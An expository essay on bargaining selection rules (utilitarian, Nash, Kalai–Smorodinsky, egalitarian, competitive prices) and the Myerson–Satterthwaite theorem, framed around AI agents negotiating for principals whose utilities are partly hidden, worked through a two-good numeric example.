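# Selection rules for bargaining between AI agents whose utilities are only partly observable

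## Why two parties who trade can settle in many places

Two parties face a bargaining problem when more than one possible deal would benefit them both. The sale of a used bicycle to a neighbour is one example. *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950), includes trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union among its examples. Software now does some of this bargaining. *Who Should Know What?*, by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), mentions Walmart's automated negotiation with its suppliers. An agent is the AI system that negotiates, and its principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for.

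A selection rule is a principle for picking one deal from the many that would benefit both parties. Examples include the utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. Applying most of these rules requires knowing how much each side values each outcome, which negotiators have reason to keep private.

The simplest case is the sale of a single item. The seller has a reservation price, the least she would accept, and the buyer has his own, the most he would pay. If hers is $40 and his is $80, a price of $45 leaves her $5 ahead and him $35 ahead, and a price of $75 does the reverse. At any price from $40 to $80, their gains add up to the same $40 surplus. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out, any price in that range is efficient, and the price only divides the surplus. Efficiency therefore requires the pair to trade but does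 not determine the price.

With several goods, the parties must also find out which exchange to make. Three terms help describe this choice. A party's utility is a number that measures how much it values an outcome. Its disagreement payoff is the utility it gets if the parties make no deal, including the value of its best outside option. Its gain is its utility from the deal minus its disagreement payoff. When agents negotiate, these numbers describe their principals, and each agent relies on what it has learned about those numbers.

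### An example with two goods

Agent A owns 10 units of good Y, and agent B owns 10 units of good X. A values each unit of X at 4 and each unit of Y at 1, while B values each unit of X at 2 and each unit of Y at 3. Each agent's utility is the total value of the units it holds, as in Nash's example of two men bartering and in the trading game that Erdogan and colleagues gave to language models. Without trade, A's utility is 10 and B's is 20.

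Suppose A swaps five units of Y for five units of B's X. A gives up 5 in value and receives 20, so it gains 15. B gives up 10 and receives 15, so it gains 5. As long as A still has some Y and B still has some X, swapping one more unit of each adds 3 to A's utility and 1 to B's. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off, so the five-for-five swap is not Pareto-efficient.

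Pareto-efficient deals leave A with no Y or B with no X. The full swap does both, with gains of 30 for A and 10 for B. If B receives all the Y but keeps k units of X, the gains are 30 − 4k for A and 10 + 2k for B. If A receives all the X but keeps m units of Y, the gains are 30 + m for A and 10 − 3m for B.

| Deal | A ends with | B ends with | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 Y | 10 X | 0 | 0 |
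| Five for five | 5 X, 5 Y | 5 X, 5 Y | 15 | 5 |
| B keeps 7.5 X | 2.5 X | 7.5 X, 10 Y | 0 | 25 |
| B keeps 5 X | 5 X | 5 X, 10 Y | 10 | 20 |
| Full swap | 10 X | 10 Y | 30 | 10 |
| A keeps 3.33 Y | 10 X, 3.33 Y | 6.67 Y | 33.3 | 0 |

A short calculation shows that every deal on these two segments is efficient. Let A end up with x units of X and y units of Y. Its gain is then 4x + y − 10, and B's is 30 − 2x − 3y. Add A's gain to twice B's, and the x terms cancel: the total is 50 − 5y, which can never exceed 50. Every deal in which B receives all the Y (y = 0) reaches that ceiling. A change that helped one party and did not hurt the other would push the total above 50, so no such change exists. For the other segment, add three times A's gain to B's. The total is 10x, which cannot exceed 100, and every deal in which A receives all the X reaches 100. (The weights are only devices for the proof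 and carry no judgement about whose gain matters more.)

Both parties must also be willing to sign. A's gain stays at or above zero until k reaches 7.5, and B's until m reaches 3.33. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which people and AI agents trade coloured chips, uses the same limit in its benchmark, counting an allocation only if no player ends with less utility than it began with.

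### The same example as a picture

Economists draw such exchanges in an Edgeworth box. The box is named after Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, although *Thinking Outside the Box* (McLure and Montesano, 2019) traces the version in today's textbooks to Vilfredo Pareto. In this example, the box is a square ten units wide for the X and ten units high for the Y. Each point in it is one way to divide the goods, with A's share measured from the bottom left corner and B's from the top right. The parties start in the top left corner, where A has all the Y and none of the X.

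An indifference curve joins the divisions that a party values equally. Here the curves are straight lines. A's line is steep because A would give up four units of Y for one of X. It runs from the starting point down to the bottom edge at 2.5 units of X. B's line slopes gently down from the same point to the right edge at a height of 3.33. Both parties prefer any point between the two lines to no trade. The contract curve is the efficient part of that region. It runs from 2.5 on the bottom edge to the bottom right corner, which is the full swap, then up the right edge to 3.33.

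Efficient deals can lie on the border of the textbook box diagram, not only on a curve through its middle. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) puts every Pareto-optimal division at a point where the two parties' indifference curves are tangent, which fits smooth, bending curves and divisions in which each party keeps some of both goods. If the parties' indifference curves are straight lines with different slopes, they are never tangent, and the efficient deals lie on the border. Bending curves can also produce border cases. In an example from *When Do Markets Work?* (2026), one consumer ends with none of a good, on the bottom segment of the contract curve, and the outcome is efficient.

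### Edgeworth's claim

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, asked how far self-interest alone determines the terms of a contract. He called a contract a settlement if the parties could not all agree to vary it. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, notes that this is Pareto efficiency in modern terms. For two isolated parties, Edgeworth concluded, "Contract without competition is indeterminate."

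Two people who exchange two goods have two quantities to settle. They keep adjusting the quantities as long as some change helps them both, and they stop when neither can gain from a further change without hurting the other. This stopping condition gives one equation for two unknowns, so the possible settlements form a curve.

Edgeworth illustrated this with Robinson Crusoe, who offers wages, and Friday, who offers labour. At one end of their contract curve, Friday is indifferent between the contract and working for himself. At the other, Crusoe is indifferent between hiring Friday and doing without him. Both want some contract on the curve, but at every point on it they want to move in opposite directions. Edgeworth named two resulting evils, deadlock and concealment. On concealment he quoted the economist William Stanley Jevons, who said the art of bargaining lay in finding out the seller's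 lowest price without revealing one's own highest.

Competition shortens the curve. Suppose a second A and a second B, identical to the originals, join the example, and both pairs have settled at B's favourite end, where each A gains nothing. One B can desert its partner and trade with both As. It gives each of them 3 units of X, keeps 4, and takes all 20 units of Y. Each A's utility rises from 10 to 12, and the deserter's from 45 to 68. The other B, left with its original goods, must offer the As something better to win them back. The same move works against an A that insists on the opposite end. As the number of traders grows, fewer points on the curve are safe from such offers, and in the limit only the full swap remains, at a price of one Y per X. Edgeworth supposed that traders in such a market could write down what they would take at each price, without trying to hide it.

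Later economists celebrated that limit, but Baccini argues that they mistook Edgeworth's emphasis. According to Baccini, Edgeworth thought indeterminacy was the ordinary condition of economic life and politics, and wanted a "principle of arbitration" to deal with it. Baccini reads this as a principle the parties themselves could agree on rather than an outside judge, though other historians dispute that reading. Such a principle is very close to a selection rule.

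### What can be hidden

So far we have assumed that A and B can both see the whole table, as Nash did when he gave each bargainer "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". In practice a utility is often only partly observable, meaning that the other side, a mediator or even the party's own agent knows only some of its components, and it matters which ones are missing.

One trader may not know the other's disagreement payoff, which is what the other gets if they make no deal. Suppose a third trader has privately offered B goods worth 28 to B for its ten units of X. Without a deal with A, B now gets 28 instead of 20, so the full swap gains it only 2. If A knows B's values but not the offer, A may propose to keep 3 units of Y, believing that B would gain 1. B would actually lose 7, so it rejects the proposal. The disagreement payoff can also depend on something other than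 a rival offer. *Exchange Economy in Two-User Multiple-Input Single-Output Interference Channels* (Mochaourab and Jorswieck, 2013) applies the Edgeworth box to two radio links on one frequency band, where "no deal" means that each link transmits for its own benefit and degrades the other's signal.

Whether a trade can help both sides depends on how each values one good relative to the other. If B valued Y at 0.4 instead of 3, one X would be worth five Y to B and only four to A, so no exchange of A's Y for B's X could help both. Knowing only that B ranks Y above X, A can work out that the efficient deals lie along the bottom and right edges of the box. But it can't tell how much Y it could keep before B refuses, which is 3.33 units if B values an X at two thirds of a Y and only 1 unit if B values it at nine tenths. Erdogan and colleagues separate these kinds of knowledge in their trading game.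 Both inventories are public, and an agent knows either its own values alone, its own values and the other side's ranking, or both sides' exact values.

The scale of utility is harder to observe, because no choice reveals it. If we multiply both of B's values by ten, so that X counts 20 and Y counts 30, B accepts and refuses exactly the same deals and the contract curve doesn't move, but the gains from the full swap become 30 and 100. In Nash's theory, if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Setting the disagreement payoff to zero fixes b but leaves a arbitrary. Money can serve as a common scale, and Nash thought it a fair approximation where utility is roughly linear in the sums at stake, but it doesn't settle whether a dollar matters as much to one party as to the other.

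A party's attitude to risk also can't be observed from its ordinary purchases. In Nash's construction, utilities come from choices among lotteries. The numbers in the example imply that A finds 5 units of X for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between 10 units and nothing. A more cautious A would take the 5 units. Taking the square root of A's utility gives such a party. It ranks all riskless bundles as before, so the contract curve is the same, but 5 units now have a utility of 4.5, which is more than half the 6.3 for 10 units. Someone who had only seen A choose among riskless bundles could not tell the two versions apart. The difference can still show in a negotiation, because holding out for better terms risks getting no deal.

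Finally, the principal's wishes may be hidden from its own agent. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000. An agent that knows only the first figure will turn down a seller at $700, and its principal will miss a $300 gain. An agent that knows both figures can judge when to accept, but it then holds a number that would help the seller. Even a fully briefed agent may misread its principal. What an agent needs to know and what it should disclose are therefore separate questions. Another option is to give the exact figures to a mediator who proposes a deal without passing them on.

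### Known odds and unknown odds

Economists call a party's private information, such as its reservation price or disagreement payoff, its type. Many theoretical results about hidden types depend on whether the parties share a probability distribution over them, meaning that each party knows how likely the various types are and knows that the other knows it too.

In Erdogan and colleagues' single-item game, both agents learn that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each drawn from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. Suppose a buyer whose value is 80 can make one offer, which the seller will accept if it covers the cost. An offer of 50 would earn the buyer 30 if accepted, and the chance that the seller's cost is 50 or less is 30/80, so the expected gain is 11.25. An offer of 40 would earn 40 with probability 20/80, for an expected gain of 10, and an offer of 60 also has an expected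 gain of 10. The best offer is 50, which the buyer can work out without learning anything about this particular seller.

A trader cannot do the calculation without the distribution. In the same authors' auctions, three buyers and three sellers submit their prices simultaneously and cannot revise them, and nobody learns how the values and costs were generated. Under the most restrictive condition, a buyer knows only its own value and who the other traders are. A matched pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask, so the buyer can still work out the least it would earn from a trade, which is its value minus its bid. But it does not know how far below its bid the price would be, or how likely a trade is. It could look for a bid that does tolerably well whatever the sellers' costs are. In a longer negotiation it could also try to infer those costs from the sellers' offers, but a one-shot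 auction ends before it sees any.

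## Theory with utilities known: the rules and where each settles

Even if A, B and any mediator know every number in the example, the pair still has the whole contract curve to choose from. Cooperative bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that began with Nash's 1950 paper, studies rules for picking one point on that curve. According to Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do, while others treat a rule as a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. Theorists compare rules by which axioms, or properties, they satisfy.

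### Four formulas

If g_A and g_B are the two parties' gains, the utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest g_A + g_B, and the Nash rule picks the deal with the largest g_A × g_B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the efficient deal at which g_A/M_A equals g_B/M_B, where M_A and M_B are the most that each party could gain from a deal the other would still accept. The egalitarian rule requires g_A to equal g_B.

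In the example, all four choices fall on the stretch of the contract curve where B receives all the Y and keeps k units of X, so A gains 30 − 4k and B gains 10 + 2k. The sum of the gains is 40 − 2k, which is largest at k = 0, the full swap. Their product is 300 + 20k − 8k², which is largest at k = 1.25. The largest possible gains are M_A = 33.3 and M_B = 25, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects k = 2.5, where each party gets 60% of its maximum. The gains are equal at k = 3.33.

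| Rule | X that B keeps | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product | Y paid per X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 300 | 1 |
| Nash | 1.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 312.5 | 1.14 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 300 | 1.33 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 277.8 | 1.5 |

These differences arise because A and B cannot transfer utility to each other one for one. If the utilities were dollar values and they could also pay cash, they would make the full swap, for a total gain of $40, and divide it with a payment. Nash showed that his rule gives both sides the same money profit in this case, so A would pay B $10 and each would gain $20. The egalitarian rule gives the same split, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because each party's largest possible gain is now $40. The utilitarian rule does not determine the payment. Similarly, for the bicycle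 in the previous section, three of the rules give a price of $60, while the utilitarian rule allows any price from $40 to $80.

### Why Nash's axioms lead to the product

Nash's result rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the chosen deal is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible gains looks the same from both sides, the parties gain equally.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which deal the rule picks.
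- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals disappear and the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery between deals, such as a coin toss, and valued a lottery at its average utility.

Only the product rule satisfies all four, and the example shows why. Divide A's gains by 25 and B's by 12.5, so that the Nash deal has gains of (1, 1). By scale invariance, this is still the same problem. When B keeps k units of X, the rescaled gains are 1.2 − 0.16k for A and 0.8 + 0.16k for B, which add up to 2. When A keeps m units of Y instead, they add up to 2 − 0.2m. So no available deal has rescaled gains that total more than 2.

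The argument uses a larger, symmetric set of deals whose outer edge is the line where the gains total 2. The only choice from that set that satisfies both symmetry and efficiency is (1, 1). The real set lies inside the larger one and also contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice from the real set.

The argument works in general because no deal can have a rescaled total above 2. If one did, a lottery that picked that deal with a small enough probability and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not maximize the product.

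At k = 1.25, letting B keep another tenth of a unit of X would lower A's gain by 0.4 and raise B's by 0.2, and each change is 1.6% of that party's gain. At any other deal on that stretch, some small change would raise one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's. Multiplying B's utilities by ten doesn't change these percentages, so the Nash rule needs no common scale.

### Do the deals nobody picks matter?

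Critics of the Nash rule have mostly objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives, a criticism that *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) traces back to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. To illustrate their objection, suppose the parties in the example discover a new joint venture in which A would gain 20 and B 25. Nothing else changes, including the most that either could gain. Whatever B gains, the most A can gain is at least as large as before, and for many levels of B's gain it is larger. Yet the product of the gains is largest at the new deal (20 × 25 = 500), so A's gain under the Nash rule falls from 25 to 20.

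*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced the disputed axiom with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new deals appear and the other side's largest possible gain stays the same. Together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, this axiom singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. With the joint venture available, the rule picks a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the venture and a 4/9 chance of the full swap. Both parties' average gains rise, from 20 and 15 to 24.4 and 18.3.

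The proof resembles Nash's but builds up from a smaller set. Rescaling the original example so that each party's largest gain is 1 puts the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal at (0.6, 0.6). The smaller set has corners at no deal, each party's best outcome with nothing for the other, and (0.6, 0.6). This set is symmetric, so the rule must choose (0.6, 0.6) from it. Adding back the remaining deals changes neither party's largest gain, so by monotonicity neither party can end up with less. Because (0.6, 0.6) is efficient, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so the rule must still choose (0.6, 0.6).

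The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose a new regulation forbids any deal that leaves B with more than 2.5 units of X. The rule's original choice, k = 2.5, is still legal. But the most B can gain has dropped from 25 to 15, so the rule moves to k = 0.92, and B's gain falls from 15 to 11.8. B loses out because the regulation removed deals that neither party was going to make. Nash defended his axiom on similar grounds, arguing that two people who would settle on a certain deal should be willing to agree beforehand to drop some of the others. A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky can answer that the regulation has weakened B's position, since B can no longer hope for as much.

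The choice between the two axioms seems to depend on whether a party's best conceivable deal gives it any claim on the actual one. The Nash rule, however, can be derived without the disputed axiom. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cites a 2007 theorem by de Clippel that uses two other properties instead. The first is that each party should gain at least as much as it would on average if a coin toss decided who could dictate the deal, which here means at least 16.7 and 12.5. The utilitarian choice fails this test because it gives B only 10. The second is that the rule should still pick the same deal if failed talks led to a fair coin toss between that deal and no trade. The Nash choice would not change, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky gains would shift from (20, 15) to about (21.4, 14.3).

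Steinerberger scales each party's gain from 0 to 1 and looks for the bargaining problem in which two rules' outcomes are furthest apart. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, this is a problem in which player 2 can get its maximum while player 1 still gets half of its own. The Nash rule picks that outcome, (0.5, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (0.67, 0.67), which is 0.37 away. In the swap of X and Y, the distance is about 0.18.

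### Rules that compare the parties' utilities

Ehud Kalai axiomatized the egalitarian rule in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). The central axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that adding possible deals never make anyone worse off, however it changes the largest possible gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates this axiom. Under it, lifting the regulation in the example adds deals but reduces A's gain from 26.3 to 20. A mediator who wants both principals to welcome every new option therefore has a reason to prefer equal gains.

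Requiring equal gains can leave one party with less than it could have had at no loss to the other. While the regulation is in force, the largest equal gains are 15 each, yet a legal deal gives A 20 and B 15. Kıbrıs therefore lists the egalitarian rule as only weakly efficient, meaning that no other deal is better for both parties, but one may be better for one party and no worse for the other.

The case for the utilitarian rule is that it achieves the largest total benefit. Each good goes to whoever values it more, as long as neither party ends up below its disagreement payoff. The formula doesn't consider how the total is divided, and the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that utilitarianism would sacrifice everyone to a "utility monster", a being that always gains more from a sacrifice than others lose. In a mild version constructed by Steinerberger, player 1 can get its maximum while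 player 2 gets almost nothing, or each can get about half. The first option has a slightly larger sum, so the utilitarian rule selects it, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select something close to the even split.

Defenders reply that a voluntary trade can't leave anyone below the disagreement payoff, which limits how much the monster can take. A party could still gain almost nothing, though. Defenders also point out that where the parties can pay cash, the winner can compensate the loser, but this doesn't help agents that can only barter.

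Both rules also face the objection that they compare one party's units of utility with another's. Rachmilevitch asks about the sum, "What sense does it make to add 'apples to oranges'?" The same objection applies to equating utilities if they are only defined up to scale.

If B's utilities are multiplied by three, B values a unit of X at 6 and a unit of Y at 9, and its gain is 30 + 6k. The sum of gains becomes 60 + 2k, which grows with k, so the utilitarian rule moves to k = 7.5, where A gains nothing. If the rule did not have to leave A at least as well off as no trade, it would give B all the goods. Equal gains now require 30 − 4k = 30 + 6k, so the egalitarian rule moves to the full swap.

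| Rule | X that B keeps, original scale | B's utilities doubled | B's utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | anything from 0 to 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Nash | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 1.25 | 0 |

B's choices don't reveal its scale, so a mediator could not tell which column applies, even though the utilitarian recommendation moves from one end of the stretch to the other depending on the column. Overstating B's scale helps B under the utilitarian rule and hurts it under the egalitarian rule, so an agent that can choose how to report its principal's utilities would exaggerate them under the first rule and understate them under the second.

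One way to make utilities comparable is to measure them in money. Rachmilevitch notes that comparing utilities makes good sense when they represent willingness to pay on a common scale. A mediator can then apply all four rules, provided that a dollar counts equally for both parties. Another way is to divide each party's gain by its largest possible gain before adding. In the example, the relative sum is 1.3 − 0.04k, which again selects the full swap, and tripling B's utilities no longer changes the result. The mediator then needs to know M_A and M_B, as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Steinerberger's mild monster appears in this normalised version.

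The Nash rule doesn't compare units of utility, but it does treat a 1% increase in one party's gain as balancing a 1% decrease in the other's, and a person could reasonably dispute that. This gives some reason to doubt a standard textbook's claim that the Nash solution "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities", which the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes and questions.

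Scale invariance can also be defended as fair even where a common scale exists. Rachmilevitch considers two people dividing a pie and argues that one shouldn't get a better share because the other has a low willingness to pay. He also describes a link between the two families of rules. Among continuous, scale-invariant rules for two parties, only the Nash rule always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian gains. The doubled column of the table suggests why, since on that scale the egalitarian deal and one of the utilitarian deals both coincide with the Nash deal. If B's utilities are multiplied by 1.9 instead, A gains 30 under the utilitarian rule, 24.4 under the egalitarian rule and 25 under the Nash rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule A gains 20, which is less than both its utilitarian and egalitarian gains.

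### Attitudes to risk still count

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't need a common scale, but their outcomes depend on each party's attitude to risk. If A is the more cautious version from the previous section, whose utility is the square root of the original, B keeps about 2.0 units of X instead of 1.25 under the Nash rule, and about 2.9 instead of 2.5 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Kıbrıs cites a general theorem from 1981 by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that under both rules a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

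That gives each side a motive to appear willing to take risks. In an example by Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both report that they are risk-neutral, the Nash rule sets the tariff at half its maximum. If only the candidate reports being cautious, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. The candidate does better by reporting neutrality whatever the Union reports, and the Union has the same incentive.

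Each party's ranking of the deals is easier to observe than its utilities, but few rules can work from rankings alone. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1969 for two parties and a continuous range of deals. As Kıbrıs relates the theorem, the only exceptions are the rules that give one party everything and the rule that always picks disagreement. The theorem applies to rules that depend only on the pairs of utilities the parties could reach. A rule that also takes account of the goods and who owns them can avoid this limit.

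### Competitive prices as a selection rule

One such rule is to find the price at which supply equals demand and have both parties trade at it. A wants to buy X at any price below 4 units of Y, and B wants to sell X at any price above two thirds of a unit of Y. At a price of 1, A spends its 10 units of Y on 10 units of X, which is the amount B wants to sell. At a price of 2, A can afford only 5 units of X, while B still offers 10. At a price of 0.8, A wants 12.5 units, but there are only 10. The competitive price is therefore 1, and it leads to the full swap.

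This matches the utilitarian choice on the original scale, but the two differ once B's utilities triple. The competitive price does not change, because it depends only on which bundles each party prefers and what each party owns. Finding it requires no common utility scale or information about attitudes to risk.

Two bargainers might not accept the competitive price. General equilibrium theory, the standard theory of markets, assumes that no individual can influence prices, but in a market of two, each side has plenty of influence. If A could commit to paying 0.7 units of Y per X, B would still sell everything, and A would gain 33 instead of 30. Cassese and Pin (2018), in *Edgeworth Trading on Networks*, point out that economists had to imagine an auctioneer to explain how prices reach equilibrium at all. A mediator could enforce the competitive price, but then the price's authority would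 come from the mediator and not from competition. The result also depends heavily on what each side owns at the start. If A had started with 20 units of Y, the price would have been two, and A would have ended with the same 10 units of X, so the whole benefit of its extra stock would have gone to B.

Cassese and Pin drop the assumption of fixed prices and let their traders make a series of small exchanges, splitting the utility gain equally each time. In the example, an equal split means that A gives 1.5 units of Y for each unit of X. A runs out of Y after buying 6.67 units of X, and the result is the egalitarian deal. The traders reach it without an auctioneer, but each small exchange requires comparing their utilities, which trading at competitive prices does not.

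### What strategic models add

An axiom can make a rule attractive without giving self-interested agents any reason to follow it. In a second paper in 1953, Nash therefore proposed looking for games whose equilibria match the rules, a project economists call the Nash program. In his game, both parties state a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, the parties probably get only their disagreement payoffs, but with a small probability they get what they demanded. Kıbrıs reports that the equilibrium approaches the Nash deal as that probability goes to zero.

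Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is closer to ordinary haggling. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of its value. Let x be the share of the surplus that goes to whoever is making the offer. The other party will accept any share of at least δx, because that is what waiting a round to make its own offer would be worth. The proposer therefore keeps x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). For the bicycle's $40 surplus and a δ of 0.95, the proposer gets $20.51 and the other party $19.49, and they agree in the first round. Neither party can credibly threaten to hold out for more, because carrying out the threat would leave it worse off than giving in.

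The same reasoning applies to the goods. With δ at 0.95, A would offer to let B keep 1.09 units of X, and B, if it went first, would ask to keep 1.41. Each offer leaves the other side just willing to accept, so both give the same product of gains, about 312.3, and they lie on either side of the deal that maximizes it. As δ approaches 1, both offers approach 1.25, the Nash deal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved the general result in 1986.

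This is good support for the Nash rule, but only when both parties are equally patient and know each other's gains, since each offer depends on what the other would accept. If the buyer's δ is 0.95 and the seller's is 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets only about $13.80 of the $40. Theorists often describe such unequal positions with a weighted Nash rule, which raises each gain to a power that represents bargaining strength before multiplying.

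Eric van Damme's 1986 game applies to agents that follow different rules. Each party names a selection rule. If the two rules conflict, neither party may get more than its own rule gave it, and the parties apply both rules again to the deals that remain. Suppose A names the Nash rule and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. This caps A's gain at 25 and B's at 15. The Nash choice stays where it was, because it is still available and removing other deals doesn't affect the Nash rule, a property that critics dislike. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves from k = 2.5 to 1.82, since B's largest gain has shrunk, then to 1.52, and eventually to 1.25. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash rule.

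Other games lead to other rules. Kıbrıs mentions one that Hervé Moulin designed in 1984, whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal. Rasmusen obtains a fifty-fifty split from a model in which toughness can cause talks to break down, because whoever has the bigger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough. Models of how conventions evolve also lead to different rules. Cassese and Pin cite one in which a population that learns from experience arrives at the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and another in which deliberate experiments with new terms lead to the Nash rule. A strategic model therefore supports a rule only as far as its procedure resembles the negotiation at hand.

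Artificial agents may also negotiate far more often than any one person, and in more than one role. De Jonge builds on this in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023). Classical rules assume a continuous range of deals, but software often chooses from a finite list, so he models the choice of how far to concede as a game. Because that game can have several equilibria, he chooses among them by assuming that an agent will play each side equally often, which favours the deal with the largest sum of utilities.

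The swap of X and Y shows why. An agent that plays A half the time and B half the time would gain an average of 20 per negotiation under the utilitarian rule, 18.75 under Nash, 17.5 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 16.7 under the egalitarian rule. It would accept the poor deal as B to get the good one as A. This also answers part of the objection about fairness, since the gains even out over time. But this holds only if gains in both roles count on the same scale and go to the same principal. A purchasing agent whose principal only buys has no second role in which to make up for a bad deal.

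### What each rule must observe

All five approaches require knowing which bundles of goods each party prefers. Their other requirements differ, so a missing fact can be harmless under one rule and serious under another. For example, B's private outside offer, worth 28, doesn't change the utilitarian choice, the full swap, which still gains B 2. Under the Nash rule, the offer raises the amount of X that B keeps from 1.25 units to 3.25, so a mediator who doesn't know of it would pick the wrong deal, and B would have a motive to invent such an offer. In the table, "strength of preference" means how much more a party values one improvement than another, as its choices between gambles would reveal.

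| Rule | Disagreement payoffs | Strength of preference | Common scale for both parties | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Only to check that neither party loses | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Each party's largest possible gain |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Competitive prices | Only to check that neither party loses | No | No | What each party owns at the start |

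## Theory with hidden reservation prices: why some good trades are lost

A mediator who applies one of these rules often knows the parties' utilities only from what they report. In the bicycle example, the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay as much as $80. Suppose neither knows the other's reservation price, and each thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A mediator asks both for their reservation prices and promises a sale at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. If both answer honestly, the price is $60 and each gains $20.

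But if the buyer expects the seller to be honest, he does best by claiming that his limit is $53.33. That lowers the price to $46.67, so he gains $33.33 and she gains $6.67. If the seller's reservation price were $60, this understatement would lose him a purchase worth making, but on average the lower price makes up for that risk. The seller has a similar reason to overstate her limit, and when both misstate their limits, some pairs who could have traded at a profit fail to trade.

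### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any mechanism could avoid such losses. A mechanism here is a procedure that uses the parties' reports to determine whether the item changes hands and how much the buyer pays.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully when the other does. The midpoint mediator is not incentive compatible. A mechanism is individually rational if each party, knowing its own reservation price but not the other's, expects to gain at least zero by taking part. A party can still lose in a particular case.

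Parties can also haggle for weeks, submit sealed bids or set deadlines, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check every possible procedure. In any equilibrium of any bargaining game, each party has a plan that specifies what it would do at each reservation price it might have. Suppose a mediator takes both plans, asks the parties for their reservation prices, carries out the plans and imposes the result. A buyer who lied would make the mediator follow the plan of a buyer with a different reservation price. If he gained from this, he could also have gained in the original game by acting like that other buyer, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new procedure, and it leads to the same outcomes as the original plans. So if no incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve a result, no bargaining procedure can achieve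 it in equilibrium.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no mechanism can be incentive compatible and individually rational and also guarantee trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that the two reservation prices are independent and that each can fall anywhere in some interval, with the two intervals overlapping so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. It also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral and that their utility is money plus the value of the item if they hold it. The single-item game that Erdogan and colleagues gave to language models meets both conditions on reservation prices, since costs and values share one range and the instructions state that each agent's own figure carries no information about the other's.

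The proof calculates how much buyers and sellers must expect to gain if they are to report their reservation prices honestly. Let $100 be one unit, so that both reservation prices lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a mechanism carries out every worthwhile trade. A buyer with a limit of 0.60 then buys 60% of the time. A buyer with a limit of 0.61 could claim a limit of 0.60 and get the same treatment, but each purchase would be worth 0.01 more to him. To keep him honest, the mechanism must let him expect to gain at least 0.006 more than the buyer with a limit of 0.60. Adding up these steps from a limit of zero shows that a buyer with limit v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with reservation price c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

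So the two parties together must expect a total gain of 1/3. But half of all pairs have no worthwhile trade, and the other half have an average surplus of 1/3, so trade yields only 1/6 per pair on average, which leaves the mechanism 1/6 short.

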